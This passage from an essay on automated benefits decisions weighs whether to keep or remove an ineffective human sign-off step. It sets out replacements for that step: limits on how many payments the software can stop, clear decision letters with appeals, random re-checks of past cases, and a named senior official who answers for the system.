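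Finally, some hold that a person must make certain decisions even if software would make fewer mistakes. Reuben Binns, who writes about law and computing, defends human judgement on grounds of individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits and not only by its similarity to earlier ones. Claimants bear the extra errors, since the failed gate in the example above produces 15 more wrong decisions per 1,000 than the software alone. A defender of the principle can accept those errors when a person actually made the decision, but not when a person signed a file without reading it. The principle therefore supports repairing a failed gate or giving the whole decision back to a person, but not keeping the gate as it is. An institution that relies on this principle should publish how many extra errors result.

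### What replaces a removed gate

Before it removes a gate, the office has to confirm that the law allows the decisions to be made without a person. It also has to have limits, an appeal process and a named person in charge in place by the day the gate ends.

The limits should take effect before the software acts. They might prevent the payment system from stopping more than 85 payments a week, when it usually stops 60, or from reducing any household's income by more than a fixed amount in a month. A faulty update would then reach a limit after dozens of cases instead of thousands. Someone has to investigate why a limit was reached before raising it, or staff will treat it as another prompt to dismiss.

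An appeal is useful only to people who know what to dispute, so the decision letter should state the fact that decided the case, such as a wage from a particular employer, and give a telephone number that a person answers. If someone could lose their home because a payment stops, the payment should continue until the appeal is over. The person who hears the appeal needs the full file and the power to change the result, and should form a view before seeing the software's recommendation.

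Many people with a good case will never appeal, so the office also has to look for errors itself. Removing the gate frees 60 hours a week, enough for 40 one-hour appeals and 100 random 12-minute re-examinations. The re-examinations also show whether the software's error rate has risen enough to make a gate worthwhile again.

The responsible person should be a senior official who chose to use the software or who can switch it off. A former reviewer with neither power would become a "moral crumple zone", an existing term that Passi and Singh use for someone who absorbs the blame for failures they could not prevent. Passi and Singh also want organisations to define in advance what counts as an incident, and to make access to the vendor's records a condition of buying the system. The official will need both, because it is hard to answer for a wrong refusal when the vendor holds the only explanation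 and won't release it. The letters to claimants should carry the official's name and state plainly that software made the decision.
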